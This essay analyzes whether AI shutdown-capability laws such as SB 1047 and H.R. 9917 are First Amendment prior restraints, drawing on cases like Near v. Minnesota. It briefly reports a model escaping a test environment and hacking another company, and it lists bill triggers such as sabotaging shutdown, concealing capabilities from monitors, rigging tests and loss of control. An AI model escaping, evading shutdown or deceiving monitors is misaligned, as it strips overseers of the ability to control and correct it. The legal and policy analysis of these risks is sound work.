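# Shutdown-capability duties for AI models and the prior restraint objection

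## Shutdown duties, prior restraints and why the classification matters

A shutdown-capability duty legally requires the developer of an AI model to keep the technical means of stopping it, whether or not anyone ever uses them. California's legislature passed the first well-known version in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a federal version, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). That bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue a shutdown order, which requires a developer to stop or limit a running model.

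People read what AI models write and use the models to write things of their own, so a law about switching them off raises a question under the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Much of the answer depends on how American judges classify the law, because the classification determines how much the government has to prove. The same shutdown statute could be almost certain to be struck down under one classification and almost certain to be upheld under another.

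### What it means to stop a model

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers, as many as trillions of them, that training has adjusted until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of proposals to restrict dangerous AI, describes weights as instructions to a machine, unlike the readable code that engineers discuss with one another. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Most large commercial developers sell hosted access, so the weights stay on servers the developer controls and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A developer can also release open weights, which anyone can download and run.

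In principle, a developer can easily stop a hosted model by halting inference on its servers, which cuts off every user at once. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, in its sponsor's copy of July 13, lists milder steps: cutting off a single account or pattern of use, slowing inference, disabling one capability, and moving users to an earlier version. None of these measures destroys the model. The same text would require a developer under a shutdown order to preserve the weights, so a stopped model could later be restored.

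A developer that publishes a model's weights can turn off its own servers but not the copies on other people's machines. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI has released one such model, Kimi K3. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* describes officials and AI leaders debating whether to restrict models of this kind. A developer can also lose control of a closed model if a customer runs it independently. When Anthropic sued over a Trump administration ban on its AI tool, its attorney told the court that the company could not turn off or alter a model in military use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

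### Prior restraint and subsequent punishment

A prior restraint is an official order or licensing rule that forbids speech before it takes place. The Supreme Court's definition, which Mark and Scher take from *Alexander v. United States* (1993), covers "administrative and judicial orders" that forbid communications in advance, with injunctions and temporary restraining orders as the standard examples. A newspaper is also under a prior restraint if its editor has to clear the next issue with a judge. A subsequent punishment is a penalty that comes after speech or conduct, such as a fine, a prison term or an award of damages against a newspaper that has printed a libel.

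The distinction comes from English history. Until 1695 England licensed all presses and printers, and nobody could lawfully publish anything without the approval of state or church. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* describes the struggle for liberty of the press as a struggle to publish without that license. The founders of the United States regarded the practice as harmful to democracy, according to the Free Speech Center, a First Amendment reference site. Early American judges read the constitutional guarantee as mainly a ban on licensing and similar restraints. *Freedom of Speech and of The Press* quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1907 that the main purpose of such provisions was to prevent prior restraints, and that they did not prevent later punishment of speech contrary to the public welfare.

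Courts long ago extended the First Amendment to punishments as well, but they remain especially hostile to restraints in advance. Any system of prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" in the Supreme Court. The Court first struck down a law on this ground in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a case about closing a newspaper. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

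The Court treats a prior restraint as worse than a later penalty mainly because the restraint can suppress a communication before anyone has properly determined that the First Amendment leaves it unprotected. A later penalty lets the words reach their audience first, and the judge who rules on them knows what they were. The Court has therefore held that an injunction against showing a film in the future needs more justification than a criminal sentence for having shown one.

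Justia concludes, however, that the Supreme Court has never produced a cohesive account of what counts as a prior restraint and what the exceptions are. Cities may require parade permits if officials consider only the time, place and manner of the event. The Court has even allowed film censorship boards if they follow strict procedures. California's highest court held in 2003 that only content-based injunctions call for prior restraint analysis. An AI shutdown order always comes before the outputs it prevents, but on the California court's approach, timing alone would not make it a prior restraint.

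### Four ways to classify a shutdown law

Prior restraint is the least favorable classification for the government. If a court saw a shutdown order as a flat prohibition on speech, the government would need something close to the showing that Justice Stewart described. Courts treat licensing schemes somewhat more leniently. Mark and Scher call these schemes administrative prior restraints and expect courts to uphold a licensing scheme for AI models if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

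A court might instead find that the law is content-based, meaning that it targets speech because of what it communicates. The law would then face strict scrutiny, which requires it to be the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Very few laws pass. In the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court had "only once" held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and satisfied it. That case was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court deferred to the executive on national security and upheld a ban on material support for foreign terrorist organizations.

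A shutdown law could fall into this category if what a model writes triggers the shutdown. Mark and Scher see "a legitimate chance" that courts would treat even mandatory safety tests as content-based, because the tests examine text. Strict scrutiny may not follow automatically. Justice Elena Kagan, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), noted that the Court has often reviewed content-based laws less strictly when they favor no viewpoint and give no real reason to suspect censorship.

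An incidental burden is an effect on speech from a law aimed at something other than speech. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien*, decided in 1968, which upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned there that when one course of conduct combines "speech" and "nonspeech" elements, a sufficiently important interest in regulating the nonspeech part can justify incidental limits on expression. The regulation has to meet four conditions:

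1. It lies within the constitutional power of the government.
2. It furthers an important or substantial governmental interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than the interest makes essential.

This is a form of intermediate scrutiny. In practice the test is less strict than the word "essential" suggests, because the Court now asks whether a law burdens substantially more speech than necessary and does not insist on the least restrictive means. Governments often win under it. Mark and Scher cite several lower-court decisions that upheld restrictions on software because the restrictions targeted what the code did, not what it might express.

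The government cannot get this easier test just by describing its law as a regulation of conduct. *Chiles* concerned Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, as the state applied it to a counselor who only talks with her clients. Colorado argued that its law mostly regulated treatment and reached speech incidentally, but eight justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a burden on speech is incidental if the law restricts speech only because of its close tie to unlawful conduct, or if it restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. The proportion of conduct the law covers is irrelevant, he wrote. His example of the second kind of burden was a ban on outdoor fires, which would apply to someone burning a flag in protest. A shutdown law resembles the fire ban if its purpose is to stop dangerous behavior by a machine, but the comparison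 is harder to make when the machine mostly produces text.

Finally, a court could treat the shutdown law as general regulation, like a building code, that raises no First Amendment question. States also license many businesses for health and safety reasons, which can have nothing to do with suppressing speech, as FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* notes. The shutdown law would still have to pass rational-basis review, as all legislation must, but it would pass if any reasonably conceivable set of facts could justify it.

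| Classification | What the government must show | Who usually wins |
|---|---|---|
| Prior restraint | For an order against speech: near-certain, immediate and irreparable harm. For a licensing scheme: clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, with the burden on the government | The speaker |
| Content-based law (strict scrutiny) | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to achieve it | The speaker, almost always |
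| Incidental burden (intermediate scrutiny) | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden not substantially greater than necessary | The government, often |
| General regulation (rational basis) | No proof; any conceivable rational justification is enough | The government, nearly always |

*Paxton* illustrates how much the choice of standard can affect the outcome. Texas had required pornographic websites to verify that their visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The court of appeals applied rational-basis review and let it stand. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both standards, held that the law burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally, and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

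### Facial and as-applied challenges

The result also depends on what the challenger asks for. A facial challenge asks a court to hold the statute invalid for everyone. In a First Amendment case, the challenger must show that the statute's unconstitutional applications are "substantially disproportionate to the statute's lawful sweep". An as-applied challenge contests only the statute's use against a particular person or activity and leaves it otherwise in force. The counselor in *Chiles* brought an as-applied challenge. She accepted that Colorado could ban physical interventions and objected only to the law's effect on her conversations. She could sue before being penalized because she faced a credible threat of enforcement, which Colorado refused to disavow.

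A developer could bring a facial challenge to a shutdown-capability duty as soon as it became law, but the challenge would have to account for all the situations in which an off switch stops something other than protected speech, such as an AI agent interfering with a power grid. A challenge to a particular shutdown order would give the judge a much more concrete record of what the model was doing, what the official feared, and what users lost when it stopped, but the model might already be offline by then. The *Chiles* route lies between these two, and would be open to a developer with good reason to expect an order against a specific model.

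### The question and three answers

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a shutdown duty for AI models. SB 1047 never took effect, and the federal bill dates only from July. The nearest decision is an April 2026 order requiring OpenAI to cut off one ChatGPT user. OpenAI suggested that this might infringe the user's First Amendment rights, relying on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law barring registered sex offenders from social media. The judge did not discuss the point, according to a secondhand account in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

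Other AI cases have concerned disclosure. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, call California an early test case for laws that make developers publish information about their models. One court has refused to block the state's law on training data and, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, analyzed the required disclosures as commercial speech under intermediate scrutiny. A ruling on disclosure does not settle whether the government may require a developer to shut down its model.

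It is still open to argument whether a law that makes developers keep an off switch, or lets an official order its use, is a prior restraint on speech or a regulation of conduct that only incidentally burdens speech. Those who see a prior restraint compare the shutdown of a widely used model to the closing of the newspaper in *Near*. They can cite Barthold (2026), who argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs through the public's right to receive information and developers' editorial choices about training and guardrails.

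Those who see an incidental burden rely on cases in which the government responded to a legal violation by closing or seizing a business that dealt in speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed the closure of a bookstore where prostitution took place, and in *Alexander* it allowed the forfeiture of an adult entertainment business after its owner's racketeering conviction.

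The remaining answer is that there is no protected speech to restrain. On this view, a running model is a machine in operation, and the law may require an off switch as it would for other dangerous machinery. Mark and Scher partly agree. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but probably does protect the text that people use a model to create.

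## What the shutdown bills require

The bills and proposals of 2024 to 2026 would place quite different requirements on developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to build an off switch and write down when they would use it, but no state agency could have ordered them to use it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give that power to a federal official. A court would rule on particular provisions, and some of those most likely to stop a model do not contain the word "shutdown".

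### SB 1047 as passed

The two houses of the California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on August 28 and 29, 2024. The bill would have applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, that meant models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations. Coverage therefore depended on the scale of the training, not on what the model wrote.

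The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of three things:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model that the developer controls;
- all derivatives of covered models that the developer controls, including unmodified copies, fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software.

Besides cutting off the public, a full shutdown would have ended the developer's internal use of the model and any training run in progress, when the model might have had no outside users. The bill defined no milder step, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities.

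Amendments in 2024 limited the duty to models under the developer's control, so developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded. Other amendments made the duty last longer. An early version would have let it lapse once the developer could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the bill, lists removing this "limited duty exemption" among the committee's proposed changes, and the version that passed does not include it.

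A developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began the initial training of a covered model, and so before the model could produce any output. The bill did not set a deadline in hours or minutes for "promptly" or prescribe a technical method. It required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

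SB 1047 let each developer choose which events would require a shutdown, rather than listing them in the bill. The developer had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". It had to publish a redacted copy, show the full text to the state attorney general on request, and review the protocol every year. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance annually. Another provision required developers to ensure that the protocol "is implemented as written". On a natural reading, a developer whose protocol promised a shutdown if someone stole the model's weights would have broken the law by leaving the model running after a theft.

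Another provision came closer to a mandatory shutdown. It prohibited a developer from using a covered model, or making it available to the public, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill's examples of critical harm were:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
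- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a human did it.

Other harms of comparable severity also counted. A developer that discovered such a risk in a model it had already released would have had to withdraw it, and could have kept using it only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A First Amendment challenge to SB 1047 would probably have been stronger against this ban than against the off-switch requirement, because the ban could have taken a model away from its users.

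### Cluster operators and the attorney general

The bill placed a parallel duty on companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a group of machines that were joined by a fast data center network, could perform at least 10^20 operations per second and could be used to train AI. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to have written procedures for checking who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

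That wording is broader than the developer's duty in one respect, because it applies to any model the customer controls, not just covered ones. A company with no role in making a model would also have been able to shut it down. The bill did not specify when cluster operators should do so, or require them to write down the conditions for a shutdown, as developers had to.

Enforcement was up to the attorney general, who could bring a civil action. A developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a developer that never built the off switch might have escaped a fine. Cluster operators faced much smaller penalties, with a maximum of $50,000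 for a first violation.

The attorney general could also have sought damages, an injunction and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could have used an injunction to make a developer build the missing capability, and might also have ordered a developer to stop running a model that it was offering in breach of the ban on unreasonable risk. SB 1047 gave no agency the power to order a shutdown, but a court could have ordered one by injunction, which is a standard example of a prior restraint.

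### The veto and SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). He then convened a working group, and the legislature based a narrower bill on its report.

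Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It has no shutdown-capability duty. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed a weaker requirement, that developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, this would not require developers to have that ability. The enacted law omits even the disclosure. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from September, lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

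SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents". These include a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer must report such incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but does not have to stop the model. It must also comply with its own framework, and each failure carries a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 therefore requires a company to halt a model only in circumstances where the company has committed to doing so in its published framework.

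### Who and what H.R. 9917 covers

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on July 23, 2026 with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two episodes in support. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the second, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking ability. The sponsors considered that law an awkward tool for the purpose.

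The U.S. House of Representatives bill applies to a company that meets all of the following conditions:

- It operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or operates a system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

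H.R. 9917 counts only revenue from the covered technology toward its $500 million threshold. SB 53 uses the same threshold but counts all of a developer's revenue, so a large company with a small AI business could be covered by the California law but not the federal bill. But H.R. 9917 is not limited to developers, so a company that built a very successful product on someone else's model could be covered as the operator of a system that incorporates that model.

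The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so both dollar figures could change. The Secretary's factors include how a company makes its model weights available, which could affect the treatment of open weights.

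### The four capabilities

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. stop inference;
2. terminate users' access;
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
4. shut down the technology.

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. Unlike SB 1047, it does not mention training runs in this list. The Secretary must consider the bill's milder measures, such as slowing inference, when writing the rule, but the bill would not automatically make them mandatory.

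The power to suspend individual users is the most unusual of the four. Either the company or the Secretary could identify an account or pattern of use as posing a risk of a covered incident (the bill's term for an event that allows a shutdown order) or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Terms of service often restrict what people may use a model to write, so this power comes closer to regulating users' speech than a switch that stops the whole system does. But the provision requires only that the company be able to suspend such users. Any duty to suspend them would have to come from elsewhere in the law.

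### The four covered incidents

A covered incident is any of these events, provided that it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws under controlled conditions:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the technology;
2. conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
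3. concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without authorization. But these only illustrate the definition, which on its face covers any unintended goal. A coding agent that rigs its tests to pass when its developer wanted a working program might qualify. The sabotage clause is also broad because it does not specify who commits the sabotage, so it could apply to an employee who blocked a shutdown instruction as well as to a model that did.

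Only the clause on deaths and damage requires actual harm. None of the four clauses refers to the subject or viewpoint of a model's outputs, although an official might well have to read outputs to decide whether a model was concealing something.

The press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu presents the bill as a response to both of the sponsors' examples, but the text seems to supply a clear shutdown power for only one, the escape of GPT-5.6 Sol. That escape began in a test, but the exception for testing is hard to apply once a model has left the controlled environment and broken into another company's systems. The Anthropic case is more difficult because great skill at hacking is not a covered incident by itself. Without concealment, sabotage, serious harm or loss of control, the Secretary could not issue an order under this bill.

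### The order power and the penalties

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", including any of the four actions the company must be able to carry out. A company that must be able to suspend a user could therefore be ordered to do so.

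The bill's order power requires a past incident, but the incident need not have been catastrophic or even harmful. Credible risk appears only in the graduated framework that the Secretary must consider when writing the capability rule. The text therefore differs somewhat from the description given by one of the bill's supporters, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said it would let the government act when a model poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

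A company that receives an order must preserve the model weights and records of the system's operation, notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site, and report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered. The company may ask for reconsideration and go to a federal appeals court, but a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

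The maximum civil penalty is $2 million a day for violating the act, or $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, which include the duty to obey an order. The Secretary can impose penalties only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider factors such as the company's culpability and good faith. The Justice Department can also sue over a violation, including one that is about to happen. Minor violations do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery.

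### Senator Kennedy's bill

In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an *AI Emergency Button Act*, which he said would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating the switch. As he described it, the bill resembles the off switch provision of SB 1047 more than it resembles H.R. 9917.

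Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected. He argued that a requirement without clear limits might apply to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

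The objection blocked expedited passage, and the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called this the latest of several failures by Congress to advance AI legislation. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had counted three AI bills before Congress, including Kennedy's, none of which had a timetable for a vote.

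### California returns to the subject

Two days after Paul's objection, Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. The order asked a group of four experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits, but it did not require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The group included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

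The state published the resulting recommendations on November 18, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them. Under them, companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would restrict how companies develop and use AI even if no model had misbehaved.

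Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. SB 1047 did not explicitly require this demonstration. The story also reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. H.R. 9917 does not require the Secretary to wait for a refusal.

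These proposals have no legal force yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", as Lost Coast Outpost reports. Montana has already enacted a law that touches on the subject, the Right to Compute Act of 2025, but it mainly limits government restrictions on computing. Its AI safety provision covers those who let AI systems control critical infrastructure and imposes no general duty on developers of large models.

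### Three kinds of provision

The bills contain three kinds of provisions. The first, a capability duty, requires a company to have the means to stop a model, and a company can comply for years without stopping anything. The second requires a company to write down what it would do, to follow that plan, or to stop when it judges that the statute forbids it to continue. The third lets a court or an official order a company to stop a particular model.

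| Measure | Duty to be able | Duty to plan or act | Government power to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Full shutdown capability before training; parallel capability for cluster operators | Write and follow shutdown conditions; withdraw a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None for agencies; courts could issue injunctions |
| SB 53 (in force) | None | Publish and follow a framework for responding to incidents; report incidents | None over a model's operation |
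| H.R. 9917 (introduced July 2026) | Four capabilities, set by rule | Report incidents within 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
| Kennedy's bill (blocked September 2026) | Kill switch in advanced models sold in the US | Companies responsible for activating the switch | None for the federal government, by Kennedy's account |
| California recommendations (November 2026) | Demonstrated ability to shut down | Verified containment and shutdown protocols | Emergency shutdown orders; caps on recursive self-improvement |

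SB 1047 would have required developers to plan for shutdowns by writing down the conditions that would trigger one. A developer that wrote strict conditions would have created a binding duty to act, while one that wrote vague conditions would have kept nearly all of its discretion. H.R. 9917 requires companies to maintain the capability to take the same actions that the Secretary can later order. A court reviewing that requirement before any order existed would have to decide whether to treat it as a safety feature or as preparation for government control. Under Kennedy's bill, a court would consider a capability requirement with no government order attached.

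## The case that a shutdown duty is a prior restraint

Industry opponents were calling SB 1047 a prior restraint before it passed. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, describes the bill as "a form of unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", where "speech" means code. The group was attacking an early draft under which developers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability. It objected that developers would have to certify this before testing anything.

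Chamber of Progress cited *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) to show that code is speech, on a page that does not mention the off switch. *Reno* concerned indecent material on the internet, and *Brown* concerned violent video games. Both decisions protected what an audience sees or plays, and neither held that program code is speech. They would support a defense of a model's outputs better than a defense of its weights.

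Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published a month after the California Senate passed SB 1047, describes two theories that the bill's critics were using. The first is that weights are code, so limiting their distribution is censorship. The second is that outputs are protected speech, so California could not ban a model's release on the ground that users could easily get bioweapon instructions from it. The article's authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that both theories were weak.

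Free-speech advocates have also objected to other AI bills. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) warns of proposals "imposing burdens directly on the developers of AI models", citing a Texas bill on algorithmic discrimination as its example. Barthold, of the think tank TechFreedom, calls a New York bill "potentially an unlawful prior restraint" because it would bar chatbots from giving advice that amounts to practicing medicine, law or another licensed profession. Barthold makes the prior restraint point in one sentence and argues at greater length that the bill would fail strict scrutiny.

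Critics of the 2026 shutdown bills have raised other objections. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, warns of harm to competition and security. According to a CyberScoop article, H.R. 9917 gives Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency "far too much discretion to decide what counts as frontier AI risk". Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

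The complaint about discretion could easily become a First Amendment argument. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, a speaker can challenge a law for giving a licensing official too much discretion, even if a better-drafted law could have banned the speaker's conduct.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) comes closer to the prior restraint argument, but it examines proposals for model licensing and the classification of AI research. None of the objections described here is a worked-out prior restraint argument against the shutdown duty itself, so that argument has to be built from the Supreme Court's cases. The most important of these is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), which concerned a Minneapolis scandal sheet.

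### *Near v. Minnesota*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned a Minnesota statute from 1925. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Near v. Minnesota*, two state legislators drafted it in reaction to personal attacks in a Duluth newspaper, the *Rip-saw*. They borrowed from the law of public nuisance, which lets courts stop activities that harm a whole community, such as running a gambling house. The statute made anyone who regularly published an obscene or a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical guilty of a nuisance.

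A county attorney could ask a judge, sitting without a jury, to forbid the publisher to continue. If the county attorney would not act, the state attorney general could sue, and if neither would, any citizen of the county could. Disobeying the injunction carried a fine of up to $1,000 or up to twelve months in jail. Truth was a defense only if the publisher also showed "good motives" and "justifiable ends".

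Jay Near and Howard Guilford started *The Saturday Press* in Minneapolis in September 1927 and published nine issues. Their articles, many of them viciously antisemitic, claimed that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling, bootlegging and racketeering in the city while officials ignored it. The paper accused the police chief of graft, and the county attorney, Floyd Olson, of knowing about the crime and failing to act. According to the paper, gangsters shot Guilford soon after the first issue. In November, Olson's office sued the publishers under the 1925 statute.

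The judge's first order, on November 22, forbade the defendants to publish or possess "any future editions" of *The Saturday Press*, whatever their contents. It also covered the existing issues and any similar publication under another name. At trial Near offered no evidence and relied on the Constitution. The judge then declared the paper a public nuisance and permanently barred the defendants from publishing any "malicious, scandalous or defamatory newspaper". Minnesota's highest court affirmed the judgment and saw no reason to think that the injunction prevented the defendants from running a newspaper "in harmony with the public welfare".

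The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that courts must test a statute by its "operation and effect" rather than its form. Minnesota's statute was framed as a way to abate a nuisance, but it let officials bring a publisher before a judge and close the paper unless the publisher proved that the charges were true and the motives good. Any attempt to resume publication was then contempt of court. Hughes wrote that this was "of the essence of censorship".

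Hughes was especially concerned about what would happen after the injunction. Near could in theory publish again, but if he accused another official of corruption, he risked jail unless the judge found the new article legitimate, so the judge would in effect be supervising his future articles. Hughes also relied on the state court's explanation that the law was passed because libel prosecutions did not suppress scandal efficiently. A legislature that passes a law for this reason wants to stop the publication, not just punish the publisher.

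Minnesota argued that the statute dealt with the business of publishing defamation, not with publication itself. Hughes answered that a publisher who has the right to print one issue without prior restraint has the right to print nine, since he "does not lose his right by exercising it." Officials who thought the paper had defamed them could sue for libel. Hughes also warned that if a judge could demand proof of truth and good motives before allowing publication, the legislature could let an administrative officer demand it too. He accepted some exceptions, such as for publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, but none applied.

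Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the four dissenters, thought the comparison with censorship "fanciful". Unlike the old English licensing system, the Minnesota law applied only after publication and only after a court had found a nuisance, and it stopped the defendants from continuing what the court had condemned. A government defending a shutdown order would probably argue, similarly, that the order followed an incident and would prevent the same system from causing another one.

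### *Vance* and *Fort Wayne Books*

*Near* protected accusations against public officials, which are close to the center of what the First Amendment is for. The government also lost the later cases, even though they involved pornography, some of it illegal.

In *Vance v. Universal Amusement Co.* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the owner of an adults-only movie theater learned that the county attorney planned to close it as a public nuisance, and sued first. A Texas statute made the habitual commercial showing of obscene films a nuisance and directed courts to enjoin it. The lower courts read this to mean that if a theater had shown obscene films, a judge could forbid it to show future films that no court had found obscene. The state could get a temporary injunction of indefinite length by showing only that it would probably win.

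Texas argued that such an injunction was no worse than a criminal law against obscenity, since both prohibited the same films. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because an injunction gives less protection when the government is wrong about a film. A theater owner on trial for obscenity can win by showing that the film is not obscene, but an owner under an injunction has to obey it while the courts consider the matter, and a judge can punish disobedience even if the film turns out to be lawful. The Court reached this conclusion even though the order came from a judge rather than a censor.

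Four justices dissented in *Vance v. Universal Amusement Co.* Two of them thought the Court should not have decided the case yet. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, argued that the statute intruded no more on free speech than a valid criminal law would. The majority held that Texas lacked the special safeguards required for restraints on future films, but it did not rule out all such restraints.

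The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fort Wayne Books, Inc. v. Indiana* (1989) concerned the seizure of three adult bookstores. Indiana had made repeated obscenity offenses a form of racketeering. In March 1984, prosecutors cited 39 earlier convictions for selling obscene publications at the stores and asked a judge to order the property seized before any trial. The judge heard only the state's side, found probable cause and signed the order the same day. The sheriff padlocked the stores, and a few days later officers hauled away the contents, including thousands of books and films. The trial court never set a trial date.

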